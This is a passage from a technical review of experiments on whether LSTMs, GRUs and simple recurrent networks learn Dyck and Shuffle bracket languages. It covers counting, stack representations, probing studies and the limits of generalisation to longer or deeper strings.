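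According to the paper, the Shuffle-2 strings came from the Dyck-2 grammar, and only the targets were different. If so, the two experiments differ only in what the network has to store. But the description may not be exact, because one of the paper's sample Shuffle-2 strings, `([())][([]])`, has crossing brackets, which the Dyck-2 grammar can't produce.

### Design and scores

Suzgun and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with one layer each. The networks had three units for Dyck-1, four for Shuffle-2 and Dyck-2, and eight for Shuffle-6. They were kept small to prevent memorization and make the states readable. Each training set had 10,000 different strings of 2 to 50 symbols, except the one for Shuffle-6, which had 30,000. Each language had two test sets of 5,000 strings, one with new strings of the same lengths and one with strings of 52 to 100 symbols. The researchers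 trained each network ten times on each language.

The table gives the percentage of strings on which the network was correct after every symbol. Each entry lists the median of the ten runs, then the lowest and highest.

| Language | Network | 2–50 symbols | 52–100 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | Simple | 41.89 (0.28–73.62) | 7.19 (0.06–24.44) |
| Dyck-1 | GRU | 100 (99.34–100) | 84.38 (67.68–95.58) |
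| Dyck-1 | LSTM | 100 (100–100) | 100 (99.98–100) |
| Shuffle-2 | Simple | 55.37 (29.42–86.48) | 2.75 (0.54–25.58) |
| Shuffle-2 | GRU | 99.93 (99.62–99.98) | 93.12 (83.70–95.18) |
| Shuffle-2 | LSTM | 100 (100–100) | 99.35 (96.84–99.98) |
| Shuffle-6 | Simple | 41.38 (0.16–54.80) | 0.15 (0–0.64) |
| Shuffle-6 | GRU | 99.81 (96.08–99.98) | 85.14 (51.96–97.30) |
| Shuffle-6 | LSTM | 100 (99.74–100) | 98.14 (82.92–99.72) |
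| Dyck-2 | Simple | 12.21 (2.96–27.46) | 0.01 (0–0.46) |
| Dyck-2 | GRU | 25.08 (5.38–49.06) | 0.05 (0–1.56) |
| Dyck-2 | LSTM | 31.29 (16.58–48.24) | 0.20 (0–1.46) |

On Dyck-1, nine of the ten LSTMs got every long string right, and the tenth missed one in 5,000. The GRU did almost as well as the LSTM at the training lengths and fell behind only on longer strings, as expected of a network whose count has a limited range. A high score at the training lengths is therefore weak evidence that a network counts properly. The GRU also did better on long strings in Shuffle-2 than in Dyck-1, although Shuffle-2 needs two counts. The extra unit in the Shuffle-2 network may have helped, as may the split into two bracket types, which keeps each count lower.

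On Dyck-2, the LSTM failed even on the strings it had trained on, with a median of 35.82% and a best run of 52.13%, though the networks may still have been right at most steps. It never fitted the task, so this was not a failure to generalize to longer strings. An LSTM with the same number of units had handled Shuffle-2 almost perfectly. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that none of their networks found a stack-like strategy. That is a fair reading of these runs, but they tried only one small network size on Dyck-2, and later researchers found that carefully tuned LSTMs do learn Dyck-2 within the training lengths.

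The same four researchers then attached a stack to recurrent networks in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019). At each step the network produces two weights that add up to 1, one for pushing and one for popping, and the new stack is the weighted average of the stack after a push and the stack after a pop. The top item feeds back into the hidden state. Networks with this kind of added memory learned Dyck languages with two, three and six bracket types.

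However, the gap between Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 depends on the task. Dave and colleagues trained LSTMs to accept or reject whole strings, and made the incorrect strings by editing correct ones. On strings longer than those in training, mean accuracy was 82.9% on Dyck-1 and 87.4% on Dyck-2. This may be partly because the Dyck-2 networks had four units and the Dyck-1 networks had two. Counting brackets is also enough to detect many of the edited Dyck-2 strings.

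Shuffle-k has since become a common test of counting. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* proves that a transformer can recognize every Shuffle-k language. The paper's LSTM baselines scored between 97.8% and 100% on three languages that counters can recognize.

### Depth in the cell state

Suzgun and colleagues plotted the states of the successful LSTMs to check that the networks were counting. For one Shuffle-6 network, they plotted the cell values of six of the eight units against the true depths of the six bracket types. Each cell follows one depth, moving in even steps as brackets of that type open and close. The plots for Dyck-1 and Shuffle-2 looked similar. They write that they chose networks with full accuracy on the test sets, but their table shows that no Shuffle-6 network got every long string right.

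Some units in some of the networks tracked the length of the string instead. Other researchers had found length counters in translation networks, where they have an obvious use, but in a bracket language length does not affect which symbols can legally come next. A unit can evidently track a quantity that the task does not require, which is also a reason for caution about the units that track depth.

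The Dyck-2 networks were harder to interpret. Suzgun and colleagues plotted one on two strings with repeated patterns and marked the steps where it made errors. They describe a periodic movement on one string and what seems to be a complex form of counting on the other. An LSTM trained only to predict the last closing bracket of a Dyck-2 string, a task that two counters can solve, also appeared to count in a complicated way.

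### One unit on one string

Suzgun and colleagues also found that an LSTM with a single unit can learn Dyck-1 and that two units are enough for Shuffle-2. In their plot of the single unit, the cell state rises at each opening bracket and falls at each closing one.

An idealized version of this unit is easy to follow by hand. Set all three gates to 1 and let the candidate be +1 for `(` and −1 for `)`. The cell c then holds the depth, and the hidden state is h = tanh(c). Suppose that the output layer computes the score for a closing bracket as σ(10h − 5). On `(())()` the unit behaves as follows:

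| Symbol | Depth | Cell c | Hidden state h | Score for `)` | Closing bracket allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.93 | yes |
| `(` | 2 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.99 | yes |
| `)` | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.93 | yes |
| `)` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| `(` | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.93 | yes |
| `)` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | no |

The score passes 0.5 when h is 0.5, which happens at a cell value of about 0.55, so the cell can be wrong by nearly half a step before any answer changes. At greater depths it can be wrong by much more. The correct answer is the same at depth 7 as at depth 6, so an inaccurate count causes mistakes only when the depth is near zero.

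This unit never uses its own previous state to set its gates. On `())(` its cell goes through 1, 0, −1 and 0, so it ends in the same state as after a correct string and keeps no record of the violation. The next-character task still exposes the error, because after `()` the unit gives a closing bracket a score of 0.01, yet the next character is one. As *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* points out, strings like this never occur in the experiment, which therefore does not test whether a network can act as a full recognizer.

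### The same count on longer strings

Suzgun and colleagues describe their Dyck-1 result as "unbounded dynamic counting". In a string of 100 symbols the depth can't exceed 50, so the test covers only a small range of counts. El-Naggar and colleagues repeated the experiment with single-unit networks and extended it to longer strings. Their ten LSTMs got practically every string of up to 100 symbols right, and the worst of them scored 99.8% on the strings of 52 to 100 symbols. On a hundred strings of 1,000 symbols, none of the ten got any right. Their first mistake came at symbol 917 on average, compared with symbol 473 for the GRUs. Only one network of any type, a ReLU network, got any of these longer strings right, and it scored 4%.

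To find out how the counts failed, El-Naggar and colleagues used strings of 2,000 symbols that repeat a block of j opening brackets followed by j closing brackets. With j = 500, the depth first returns to zero at symbol 1,000. Most LSTMs failed shortly before that, so their counts had reached zero too early. GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began. LSTMs did better when j was small.

A forget gate slightly below 1 would produce this pattern. As on a^n b^n, the error from one block grows roughly with the square of j. A string of fixed length holds fewer blocks when j is larger, so the total error grows roughly in proportion to j. Unequal steps up and down would, on their own, produce an error that depends on the number of brackets and not on j. El-Naggar and colleagues looked briefly for saturated gates in their trained LSTMs and found them in only a few.

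Among LSTMs saved at different stages of training, those with a lower validation loss tended to fail later, and the loss accounted for about half of the variation in when they failed. But the loss fell increasingly slowly, and training some networks for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) instead of 30 did not help further.

The amount and kind of supervision matter too. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023) trained LSTMs on at most 1,000 Dyck-1 strings and showed them only the symbol that came next, not the full set of legal ones. The test strings started just above the length of the longest training string. To pass, a network had to give every legal symbol a probability above 0.5% and every illegal symbol a probability of 0.5% or less. No LSTM passed on a test set as large as its training set. A small network found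 by evolutionary search with the description-length objective passed on 2,000 strings after training on 500.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* describes small recurrent networks, not LSTMs, that began training as exact Dyck-1 counters. Gradient descent moved them away from that solution and made them worse on test strings, whether or not the loss included a standard penalty on the weights.

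### What a matching curve can establish

Suzgun and colleagues judged the match between cells and depths by eye, without training a probe or intervening on the network. Still, a cell is unlikely to follow the depth through many rises and falls by accident, with a similar step at every bracket. In the Shuffle-6 network, six cells do this at once for six different depths. Depth was never a training target, so the network must have developed this arrangement because it helped with the task or because LSTMs tend to develop it.

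However, small counting errors are hard to see in a plot. If the steps up and down differ by 0.2%, which is about the size that would explain the errors of Weiss and colleagues' LSTM on a^n b^n, the count is off by at most a tenth of a step in a 100-symbol string. The plots are therefore compatible with both an exact counter and the inexact ones that El-Naggar and colleagues found.

Inspecting plots by eye is also more likely to reveal a quantity when a single cell holds it. If a network stored depth as the sum of two cells, neither cell's curve would have to resemble the depth, but a linear probe would recover it. The Dyck-2 networks may therefore have stored something more orderly than their confusing plots suggest.

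A plot also cannot show that the output depends on the cell, as the length counters demonstrate. The single-unit LSTM is a partial exception because its entire memory is one cell value and the hidden value computed from it, so its correct answers must come from those two values. In the eight-unit network, the output layer also receives the two units that are not in the plot, and only an intervention could establish how much each unit contributes.

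A later experiment on the same languages measured the match instead, though in transformers. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6, then trained a separate probe for the depth of each bracket type. They also trained probes on randomized depths to check that the probes were not just memorizing their examples. Accuracy was high on the real depths, even for linear probes, and close to chance on the randomized ones. As a further check, they applied the method to a transformer compiled directly from a known Dyck-1 program, where it also detected the depth.

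The probes were more accurate on the Shuffle languages than on Dyck-1, and their accuracy rose further with more bracket types. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that this is because the depth of each type changes less often when there are more types. In a string of limited length, each depth also tends to stay lower, which leaves fewer values to tell apart. The higher accuracy therefore need not mean that these networks count better. Tiwari and colleagues also note that their probes provide no causal information.

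## Reading depth and past brackets from networks that close two bracket types

Suzgun and colleagues judged by eye whether a cell followed the depth. A year earlier, Sennhauser and Berwick had trained probes on LSTMs trained on Dyck-2. The probes recovered the types of open brackets much better than depth, yet Sennhauser and Berwick concluded that their LSTMs had not learned the rules of the language. Two other studies from 2018 ran similar tests and reached more favourable conclusions, partly because their tasks need less memory.

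### A million strings of 100 brackets

Sennhauser and Berwick generated one million Dyck-2 strings of 100 characters each, using square and curly brackets. To get a wide range of depths and distances between matching brackets, they drew two new probabilities between 0.4 and 0.8 for each string, one for nesting and one for placing clauses side by side. Both probabilities fell to zero over the last third of the string. They used half of the strings for training and half for testing.

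The networks learned the bracket-closing task, with a single output unit choosing between `]` and `}`. Sennhauser and Berwick measure the difficulty of a case in two ways. The distance is the length of the clause that the missing bracket closes. The embedded depth is the greatest depth reached inside that clause.

The results depended heavily on the starting weights. To avoid poor solutions, each network was trained first on strings of 50 characters and then on strings of 100. The networks tested had every even number of hidden units from 2 to 50. The error rate was about 1% at 20 units and 0.38% at 50. These rates include the easy cases that need no memory.

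### What the probes recovered

Sennhauser and Berwick froze each trained network and gave their probes the hidden state h and the cell state c together. The depth probe was a single dense layer, which computes a weighted sum of the entries of h and c. Its targets for the input `{[{}[[]` are 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 3. The probe for earlier characters was a second LSTM, which output them, most recent first.

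With two hidden units, the estimated depth was wrong by 7.04 levels on average. The error fell as the networks grew, to 1.34 levels at 50 units. For comparison, Sennhauser and Berwick plot the error from always guessing the mean depth, but they give no number for it. From the two-unit network, the probe could tell little more than whether the depth was near zero or near the mean. Sennhauser and Berwick conclude that the state preserves depth only marginally.

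That describes the small networks well. In a string whose depth can reach 50, an average error of 1.34 means that the state of the 50-unit network holds a good deal of information about depth. But it probably doesn't contain a clean counter. If any cell had moved by the same step at every bracket, the dense layer could have read the depth from it exactly. The task gives the network little reason to develop such a counter, because a closing bracket always comes next and the network never has to detect an empty stack. (Bhattamishra and colleagues later decoded depth perfectly from an LSTM, with a different task and a different probe.)

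The results for earlier characters come from a network with 20 units. The probe only had to identify a bracket's shape, square or curly, so guessing would give an error of 50%. When the fourth-to-last character was a bracket that was still open, the error was below 1.8%. When the bracket's clause had already closed, the error was 33%, and the probe could not recover such brackets from about ten characters back. So the LSTM kept the brackets that could still matter and gradually lost the others, much as a stack would.

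The fourth-to-last character is a good test because of the three characters that follow it. An odd number of brackets can't all pair up with one another, so if the fourth-to-last bracket is still open, at least one later bracket must be open too. The probe was therefore recovering an item from below the top of the stack, not just the network's next output.

However, a pure stack would not be enough for such a low error. The strings `{{[{` and `{{[{}{` leave the same brackets open, in the same order. The fourth-to-last character is `{` in one and `[` in the other, and in both cases it is still open. To get both right, the probe needs some trace of the pair that has just closed. The 33% error on closed brackets suggests that the state does hold such traces for a few steps. (Another possibility is that the second LSTM received the correct characters as it worked backwards, which is a common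 way to train such decoders.)

Sennhauser and Berwick assume that an LSTM uses its limited memory efficiently, so anything a probe recovers must be relevant to the task. The length counters that Suzgun and colleagues found are a counterexample. The difference in error rates between open and closed brackets is better evidence than either rate alone, because it shows that the network treats the same character differently depending on whether it is still needed.

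### Memory and held-out distances

For each network size, Sennhauser and Berwick recorded the greatest distance and the greatest embedded depth it could handle with at most 5% error. Both grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of units, so the number of units needed grew roughly exponentially with distance and with depth.

Sennhauser and Berwick contrast this exponential growth with a theorem that memory can grow more slowly than the length of the string, but that theorem is about checking whole strings. To be ready for any closing bracket, a network needs one bit for each open bracket, so the memory it needs still grows only linearly with depth. LSTMs can come close to this requirement. Hewitt and colleagues proved that 2m hidden units are enough for two bracket types and a depth limit of m. The exponential growth therefore comes from the solutions that training found, not from a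 limit of the architecture. Sennhauser and Berwick also suggest that the extra units mainly help training avoid poor solutions.

They then tested generalization by leaving some distances or embedded depths out of the training set, in three ways:

- They trained on distances of 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on, or on odd embedded depths, and tested on the values in between.
- They trained on a random half of all distances or embedded depths and tested on the other half.
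- They trained only on distances below 11, or embedded depths below 13, and tested on larger ones.

Networks with about 10 units generalized best. With regular gaps in the training set, their average error was 5.4 times higher on the missing distances than on the trained ones, and 5.9 times higher on the missing embedded depths. When a random half of the values was missing from training, or when the test used larger values than the training set, they did much worse or did not generalize at all. Luck with the starting weights does not explain this, because in 100 runs with 10 units, even the best result on missing distances was worse than almost all the results on trained ones.

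In networks with many units, the error on missing values was 8.1 to 14.3 times the error on trained values. These ratios are large partly because the errors on trained values were so small. A large network with an error of 0.38% on trained distances, for example, would have an error of about 5% on missing distances at the highest ratio, which is still far better than guessing.

### From poor generalization to "no rules"

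Sennhauser and Berwick argue that an LSTM that had learned the right rules would generalize to new distances and depths as long as it had enough memory. Memory should not be the obstacle, because a balanced string of 100 characters has at most 50 brackets open at once, storing them takes at most 50 bits, and the largest network has 11,200 trainable parameters. Yet the networks generalized poorly. Sennhauser and Berwick conclude that the LSTM had learned a "sequential statistical approximation" to the rules instead of the rules themselves.

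The first premise is too strong, because a network can follow the right procedure over a limited range and fail outside it. The single-unit LSTMs that El-Naggar and colleagues trained on Dyck-1 visibly counted brackets, but on average their counts failed before symbol 1,000. A network could also hold an exact stack of ten brackets and have no room for an eleventh, and every finite network has a limit of this kind. The 50-bit estimate does not resolve this objection, because training only on shallow clauses does not encourage a network to reserve memory for deep ones.

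Failure on longer or deeper strings also doesn't show which procedure the network used. It would fail whether it used an exact stack with a depth limit, a stack whose contents fade, a memory of the last few characters, or a store of memorized strings. One has to look at where the errors occur to tell these procedures apart.

The tests with regular gaps provide stronger evidence, because the missing distances lie inside the training range. An exact stack treats a bracket that closes after 8 characters the same way as one that closes after 6 or 10, so a network with one should not make five times as many errors at 8. The 10-unit networks therefore probably did not hold an exact stack, even for short clauses. The results are weaker evidence about the network in which the probe found the open brackets, because that network had 20 units and was trained on all distances.

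"Statistical approximation" is also vague here. Bracket shapes are random, so no statistic about shapes can predict the answer, but a network can approximate which earlier bracket is the right partner. To exceed 99% accuracy on such varied strings, it must track nesting in some way, even if imperfectly.

Later papers have interpreted this kind of evidence in opposite ways. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) cites Sennhauser and Berwick for the claim that LSTMs can learn the grammar of Dyck languages, which fits the low error rates they reported but not the conclusion they drew. *MapFormer* (2025) infers from LSTMs' failure outside their training distribution that gating is "insufficient to emulate a stack". That doesn't follow, because Hewitt and colleagues' construction uses an LSTM's gates to hold an exact stack up to any fixed depth.

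### Different errors behind similar scores

Yu, Vu and Kuhn (2019), in *Learning the Dyck Language with Attention-based Seq2Seq Models*, ran a similar experiment on one million incomplete strings of up to 100 brackets. They did not test cases where the last character was an opening bracket. Their test of generalization was also stricter, because they excluded any string that exceeded the depth limit at any point. Sennhauser and Berwick had selected training strings by the clause being closed, so a network could still be trained on deeper nesting elsewhere in the string.

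Yu and colleagues' LSTMs had 50 units. The one that predicted only the next closing bracket scored 96.4% when the training and test strings came from the same distribution. They then trained it on values up to a third of the maximum and tested it on the full range. It made more errors but stayed well above chance, and the gap between training and test results was much smaller than in Sennhauser and Berwick's experiment. They nevertheless agree that such networks do not generalize well.

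Another network was trained to list all the closing brackets needed to complete the string. It got the first bracket right 96.3% of the time and the whole list right 82.1% of the time. Producing the whole list requires the type and order of every open bracket, so the network's state must usually have held the complete stack. This is more direct evidence than a probe gives, because the network was trained to list the brackets itself.

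The two networks predicted the next bracket with almost the same accuracy, but they made different mistakes. The network that listed all the brackets was very sensitive to the number of open brackets. The other was more sensitive to the length and depth of the clause being closed.

Both networks also made more errors at shallow points if the string had earlier gone deeper than any training string. Going too deep had evidently damaged the state, and the damage remained after the extra brackets closed.

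Yu and colleagues also compared states directly, without a probe. The strings `[<<[` and `[<<[<<[]>>` have the same open brackets, so a network that stores only those should be in the same state after both. In the network that predicted only the next bracket, the difference between the two states depended on how deep the closed clause was, and hardly at all on how many brackets were open before it. Closing a clause therefore did not fully restore the earlier state. This agrees with Sennhauser and Berwick, who used a probe and found traces of closed brackets.

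### Five extra levels of nesting

Bernardy (2018), in *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?*, reported accuracy for each position in the string. His language had five bracket types, and his training strings had at most ten brackets and so a depth of at most five. The networks learned to predict the next character, but he scored them only where a closing bracket came next. Guessing among the five types would be right about 20% of the time.

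To test deeper nesting, he took a string of ten brackets and put five random opening brackets before it and the matching closing brackets after it. An LSTM with 40 units did worst near the start of the five final closing brackets, at about 60% accuracy, then improved to nearly 90% at the end of the string. So it was better at closing the outermost pair than the pairs just inside it, even though the outermost brackets are furthest apart. The GRU got steadily worse and ended barely above chance.

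The LSTM had less trouble with length alone. In another test, Bernardy joined two strings of eight brackets and sometimes put an extra pair around them. The LSTM's accuracy never fell below 88%, while the GRU again failed at the last bracket.

Bernardy suggests that the LSTM had learned to treat the outermost pair specially. It could count the depth to work out when the last bracket was due, and separately remember the first character of the string. This is plausible, since all his networks had scored above 99% on Dyck-1, but he did not look inside the LSTM to check.

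He also built a recurrent unit with an explicit stack, which he called RUSS. It made no errors on the deeper strings when it had room for ten items, but with less room it failed on the last closing brackets, because the matching opening brackets had dropped off the bottom of the stack. The LSTM did relatively well on those closing brackets. Its errors also don't look like those of a stack that ignores new brackets when it is full, which would fail on the inner string and then close all five outer pairs correctly. So the LSTM was probably not using an exact stack that had run out of room. This pattern of errors supports Sennhauser and Berwick's conclusion better than a low overall score would.

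But 60% is three times the rate expected from guessing, so the LSTM had kept some information about the intermediate levels. Making the LSTM four times larger smoothed the curve without removing the dip. These scores may be slightly too high, because Bernardy trained each network for 100 epochs and kept the version that did best on the test strings. Yu and colleagues also object that his strings were short enough for a network to memorize. The deeper strings were new to the networks as a whole, although their inner ten brackets often were not.

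### The last missing bracket

Skachkova, Trost and Klakow (2018), in *Closing Brackets with Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed only the final bracket from each balanced string and had the network predict it. Their LSTM was right 99.96% of the time with two bracket types and 99.98% with four. The table shows how a counter for each type solves this task on `([])[([])`, which lacks its final `]`.

| Step | Symbol | Round brackets open | Square brackets open | Correct closing bracket |
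|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 0 | `)` |
| 2 | `[` | 1 | 1 | `]` |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | 0 | `)` |
| 4 | `)` | 0 | 0 | none |
| 5 | `[` | 0 | 1 | `]` |
| 6 | `(` | 1 | 1 | `)` |
| 7 | `[` | 1 | 2 | `]` |
| 8 | `]` | 1 | 1 | `)` |
| 9 | `)` | 0 | 1 | `]` |

At step 9, only the square counter is above zero, so the missing bracket must be `]`. Suzgun and colleagues point out in their paper on memory-augmented networks that this works for every balanced string missing only its last bracket. But the counters can't always identify the closing bracket earlier in the string. Both counters are at 1 at steps 2 and 6, yet the correct bracket is `]` at step 2 and `)` at step 6.

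Yu and colleagues describe another shortcut, which needs only one counter. The network tracks the total depth and stores a bracket's type whenever one opens at depth zero. In the example, that bracket is the `[` at step 5.

With two bracket types, a network can answer correctly on strings of any length by keeping a single bit that flips at every square bracket. Every bracket except one has its partner in the string, so the missing bracket is of the type that appears an odd number of times. The example contains five square brackets and four round ones, so the missing bracket is square. A perfect score on this task is therefore not evidence of a counter, let alone a stack.

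Many of the test strings were also trivial. In the harder of the two settings that Skachkova and colleagues report, their generator opened a new bracket with probability 3/8 and otherwise closed one or stopped, so in five strings out of eight the missing bracket's partner was the last character. With two bracket types, a network that got those strings right and guessed the rest would score 81%. The simple recurrent network scored only 74.2%, which they attributed to an outlier, since they ran each configuration once.

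With four bracket types, the LSTM was almost perfect at every length tested, even when the missing bracket's partner was more than 90 characters back, so its score did not depend on the easy strings. The GRU did very well up to about 20 characters and the simple network up to eight. The LSTM could therefore retain the necessary information for a long time, though that information may have been only a few bits.

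Their language-modelling results are better evidence that the LSTM had learned more than this. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each symbol. Because the strings are random, even a perfect model has a perplexity of 2.450 in the harder setting with two bracket types. The LSTM reached 2.481. A model that guessed the type of each closing bracket whose partner was not the previous character, but was otherwise perfect, would have a perplexity of about 2.75, so the LSTM must have predicted most of these types correctly throughout the strings. But the strings had only eight brackets on average, so a small memory would have been enough for most strings.

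Suzgun and colleagues trained an LSTM that learned this task in only a couple of epochs. Its cell state seemed to count in a complicated way, but they judged this by eye from a plot and did not match each cell to a particular count. Still, counting is the kind of solution one would expect, because nothing in this training requires the network to remember the order of the open brackets.

A more recent version of the bracket-closing task avoids this shortcut. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 bracket types with a depth limit of five. After every symbol, the network must output the bracket that would close the most recent open one, or a special symbol if none is open. The networks are trained on strings of at most 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 100,000. Some of the test strings open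 one bracket and then repeat a short pair many times, as in `[()()()`, so the network has to keep track of the first bracket throughout. The paper's recurrent design, which updates its state several times per symbol, still gives about 80% correct answers at 100,000 symbols. But on the repeated pairs, a network that had lost the first bracket would still be right half the time, because the answer after each `(` is just the matching `)`.

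## Reading the stack when nesting depth is limited

Longer bracket strings also tend to be more deeply nested, so a network that fails on them may have failed to retain old brackets as more symbols went by, or it may have had more open brackets than it could store. Bhattamishra and colleagues separated these two difficulties in 2020 by training LSTMs on Dyck-2 with and without a depth limit. With a limit of ten, the LSTMs got almost all of the longer strings right. The researchers also recovered the depth and the whole stack from the networks' states, although they trained the networks to make the stack readable.

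### Longer strings with a fixed depth limit

The LSTMs learned the next-character task from 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols. In one experiment the strings could nest to any depth, so a training string could reach depth 25 and a test string of 100 symbols could reach depth 50. In the other, no training or test string went deeper than 10. Bhattamishra and colleagues also ran both experiments with three and four bracket types. The table gives the percentage of strings on which the LSTM's predictions were correct after every symbol.

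| Language | Any depth, 2–50 symbols | Any depth, 52–100 | Depth up to 10, 2–50 | Depth up to 10, 52–100 | Depth up to 10, 102–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 99.5 | 75.1 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 96.0 |
| Dyck-3 | 97.3 | 54.0 | 99.7 | 96.3 | 89.5 |
| Dyck-4 | 97.8 | 50.7 | 99.9 | 95.1 | 87.0 |

Without a depth limit, the score on Dyck-2 fell by about 24 percentage points on longer strings. With the limit, it hardly changed over the same lengths and was still 96.0% on strings up to three times as long as the longest in training. Depth therefore seems to have caused most of the failures on longer strings.

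Scores still fell with length, from 99.6% on strings of about 76 symbols to 96.0% on strings of about 126, taking the middle of each length range. If errors had occurred at a constant rate per symbol, the second score would have been 99.3%, so the error rate per symbol rose roughly sixfold. Small inaccuracies may have built up in the state, or the longest strings may have spent more time near the depth limit. Either way, the networks had not learned an exact finite automaton, which would work at any length.

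They might instead have learned something close to a lookup table. With two bracket types and a depth limit of ten, there are only 2,047 possible stacks, and the training strings had up to 500,000 positions in total. A network could have seen most of these stacks in training and learned the right answer for each one separately. This explanation doesn't work for Dyck-4, which has 1,398,101 possible stacks under the same limit. Most of them cannot have occurred in training, yet the LSTM got 95.1% of the strings of 52 to 100 symbols right. Unless those strings rarely nested deeply, it must have handled many stacks it had not seen before.

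Bhattamishra and colleagues tried about 56 configurations for each dataset, with 4 to 256 hidden units and one or two layers, and averaged the scores of the five best, so the results describe well-tuned networks. They also stopped training early if accuracy reached 99% on every set, including the sets of longer strings, so those strings had some influence on when training ended. The results did not depend on one particular mix of strings, however. Within the training lengths, the Dyck-2 networks scored 99.1% on strings from a grammar that favoured nesting more than the training grammar did, and 99.6% on strings from one that favoured it less.

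### Strings deeper than any in training

In a third experiment, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on strings of 2 to 100 symbols with depths of up to 15. They then tested them on five sets of strings of the same lengths but with depths of 16 to 20. The LSTMs' accuracy fell gradually with each extra level. The transformers' accuracy also fell, but they did somewhat better than the LSTMs.

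A memory with exactly 15 places could produce a gradual decline, so the decline doesn't show that the LSTM had no fixed capacity. Suppose that a network keeps an exact count but loses the type of the oldest bracket when a sixteenth one opens. It makes no mistake until only the oldest bracket is left, and then it has an even chance of guessing the type. It would get about half of the strings right at depth 16, a quarter at depth 17 and 3% at depth 20. The overall score therefore can't distinguish a memory that has run out of places from one that fades gradually. To distinguish them, one would have to know which closing brackets the network got wrong, as Bernardy did in his test with five extra levels.

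### The disagreement with Suzgun and colleagues

In their paper on memory-augmented networks, Suzgun and colleagues also trained ordinary LSTMs on Dyck-2. Across ten runs, these LSTMs got between 36% and 63% of their training strings right, and at most 4.1% of strings 52 to 100 symbols long. Bhattamishra and colleagues later used the same task, scoring rule and length ranges, but their LSTMs got 99.5% of the shorter strings and 75.1% of the longer ones right.

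Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from their more extensive tuning. Network size does not explain it, because they also got good results within the training lengths with eight hidden units, the number Suzgun and colleagues had used. The amount of training is a likelier reason. Suzgun and colleagues trained on 5,000 strings three times, for 15,000 presentations in total, while Bhattamishra and colleagues trained on 10,000 strings up to 100 times, for as many as a million.

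If so, the earlier result shows that LSTMs learn Dyck-2 slowly, not that they can't learn it. However, most of the networks with an attached stack learned Dyck-2 in the same three epochs and then got nearly all of the longer strings right, without any depth limit.

### Reading depth from the cell state

For their first probe, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 units to predict the depth from the cell state c of an LSTM they had already trained on Dyck-2. They counted a string as correct only if the probe predicted the right depth after every symbol. The probe reached 100% accuracy, including on strings it had not trained on.

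Sennhauser and Berwick's probe had been wrong by 1.34 levels on average, even on their largest LSTM. The difference may be partly because the next-character task, unlike the bracket-closing task, requires a network to detect when the depth is zero. The probes also differed, since Sennhauser and Berwick's could only compute a weighted sum of state values, while one with a hidden layer can combine them in more complicated ways. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that any cell, or any weighted sum of cells, goes up and down in even steps as the counters for Dyck-1 did.

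A successful depth probe does not show that the network has a counter. The list of open brackets determines the depth, so the probe would also succeed on a network that stored only that list.

### Reading the stack from the hidden state

To read the stack itself, Bhattamishra and colleagues used the hidden state h. They added ten linear layers to the LSTM's output, one for each position in the stack. After every symbol, each layer classified its position as a round bracket, a square bracket or empty. Since the strings had a depth of at most ten, the ten predictions together gave the complete stack.

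They trained these layers together with the LSTM, on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. The training loss was

```
L = L_next + (1/20) L_stack
```

where L_next is the error on the next-character task and L_stack is the average error of the ten layers. The layers predicted the stack well on new strings of the same lengths, and also on strings of 52 to 150 symbols.

Bhattamishra and colleagues report two scores for each place in the stack. Accuracy is the share of strings on which the layer was right at every step. It can be misleading for the deepest places, because many strings never reach depth nine or ten, and on those strings the correct answer is always "nothing". The second score, which they call recall, therefore covers only the strings that reach the given depth.

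The result shows that an LSTM's hidden state can hold a stack of ten brackets in a form that linear layers can read, while the LSTM also does the next-character task. It does not show that ordinary training produces such a state, because the LSTM was not frozen and each training step also adjusted its weights to make the stack easier to read. If the LSTM would otherwise have stored only part of the stack, or stored it in a form that linear layers could not easily read, this training would have pushed it towards storing the whole stack readably.

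The small weight of 1/20 does not remove the problem. At the start of training, a network that gives every symbol a score of 0.5 has a next-character loss of 0.25. Ten layers that give their three options equal probability add ln(3)/20, or about 0.055, which is nearly a fifth of the total. As the LSTM learns to predict the next character well, that part of the loss approaches zero, and training then mainly corrects any remaining error in reading the stack.

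Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found direct evidence that training labels affect what a probe can read from a network. He trained some small four-layer networks to report the contents of the stack and others to report only its size. A probe could read the type of the top bracket from the networks trained on contents, but not from those trained on size. But in a check on a much larger pretrained model, this difference disappeared when he compared networks that had reached the same accuracy on their tasks.

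Takashiro and colleagues used frozen networks, with 30 bracket types and a depth limit of five. They trained a linear probe for each place in the stack, using states from strings of 10 to 40 symbols, and tested the probes on strings of 2,560 symbols. In the ordinary sequence models, which included LSTMs, the probes mostly recovered only the top bracket, or were less accurate for brackets opened longer ago. In their own recurrent design, the probes could still recover all five. But a probe trained on short strings can fail on long ones even if the state still holds the information, because the state's format has drifted.

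This objection applies less to their depth test. They kept the strings at the training lengths but let them nest to depth ten, then retrained the probes on these strings while keeping the networks frozen. The stack was again easier to recover from the network they designed than from the ordinary sequence models. So far, then, the evidence for a complete, linearly readable stack in an LSTM comes from a network trained with the stack as a target.

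### Generating every short string

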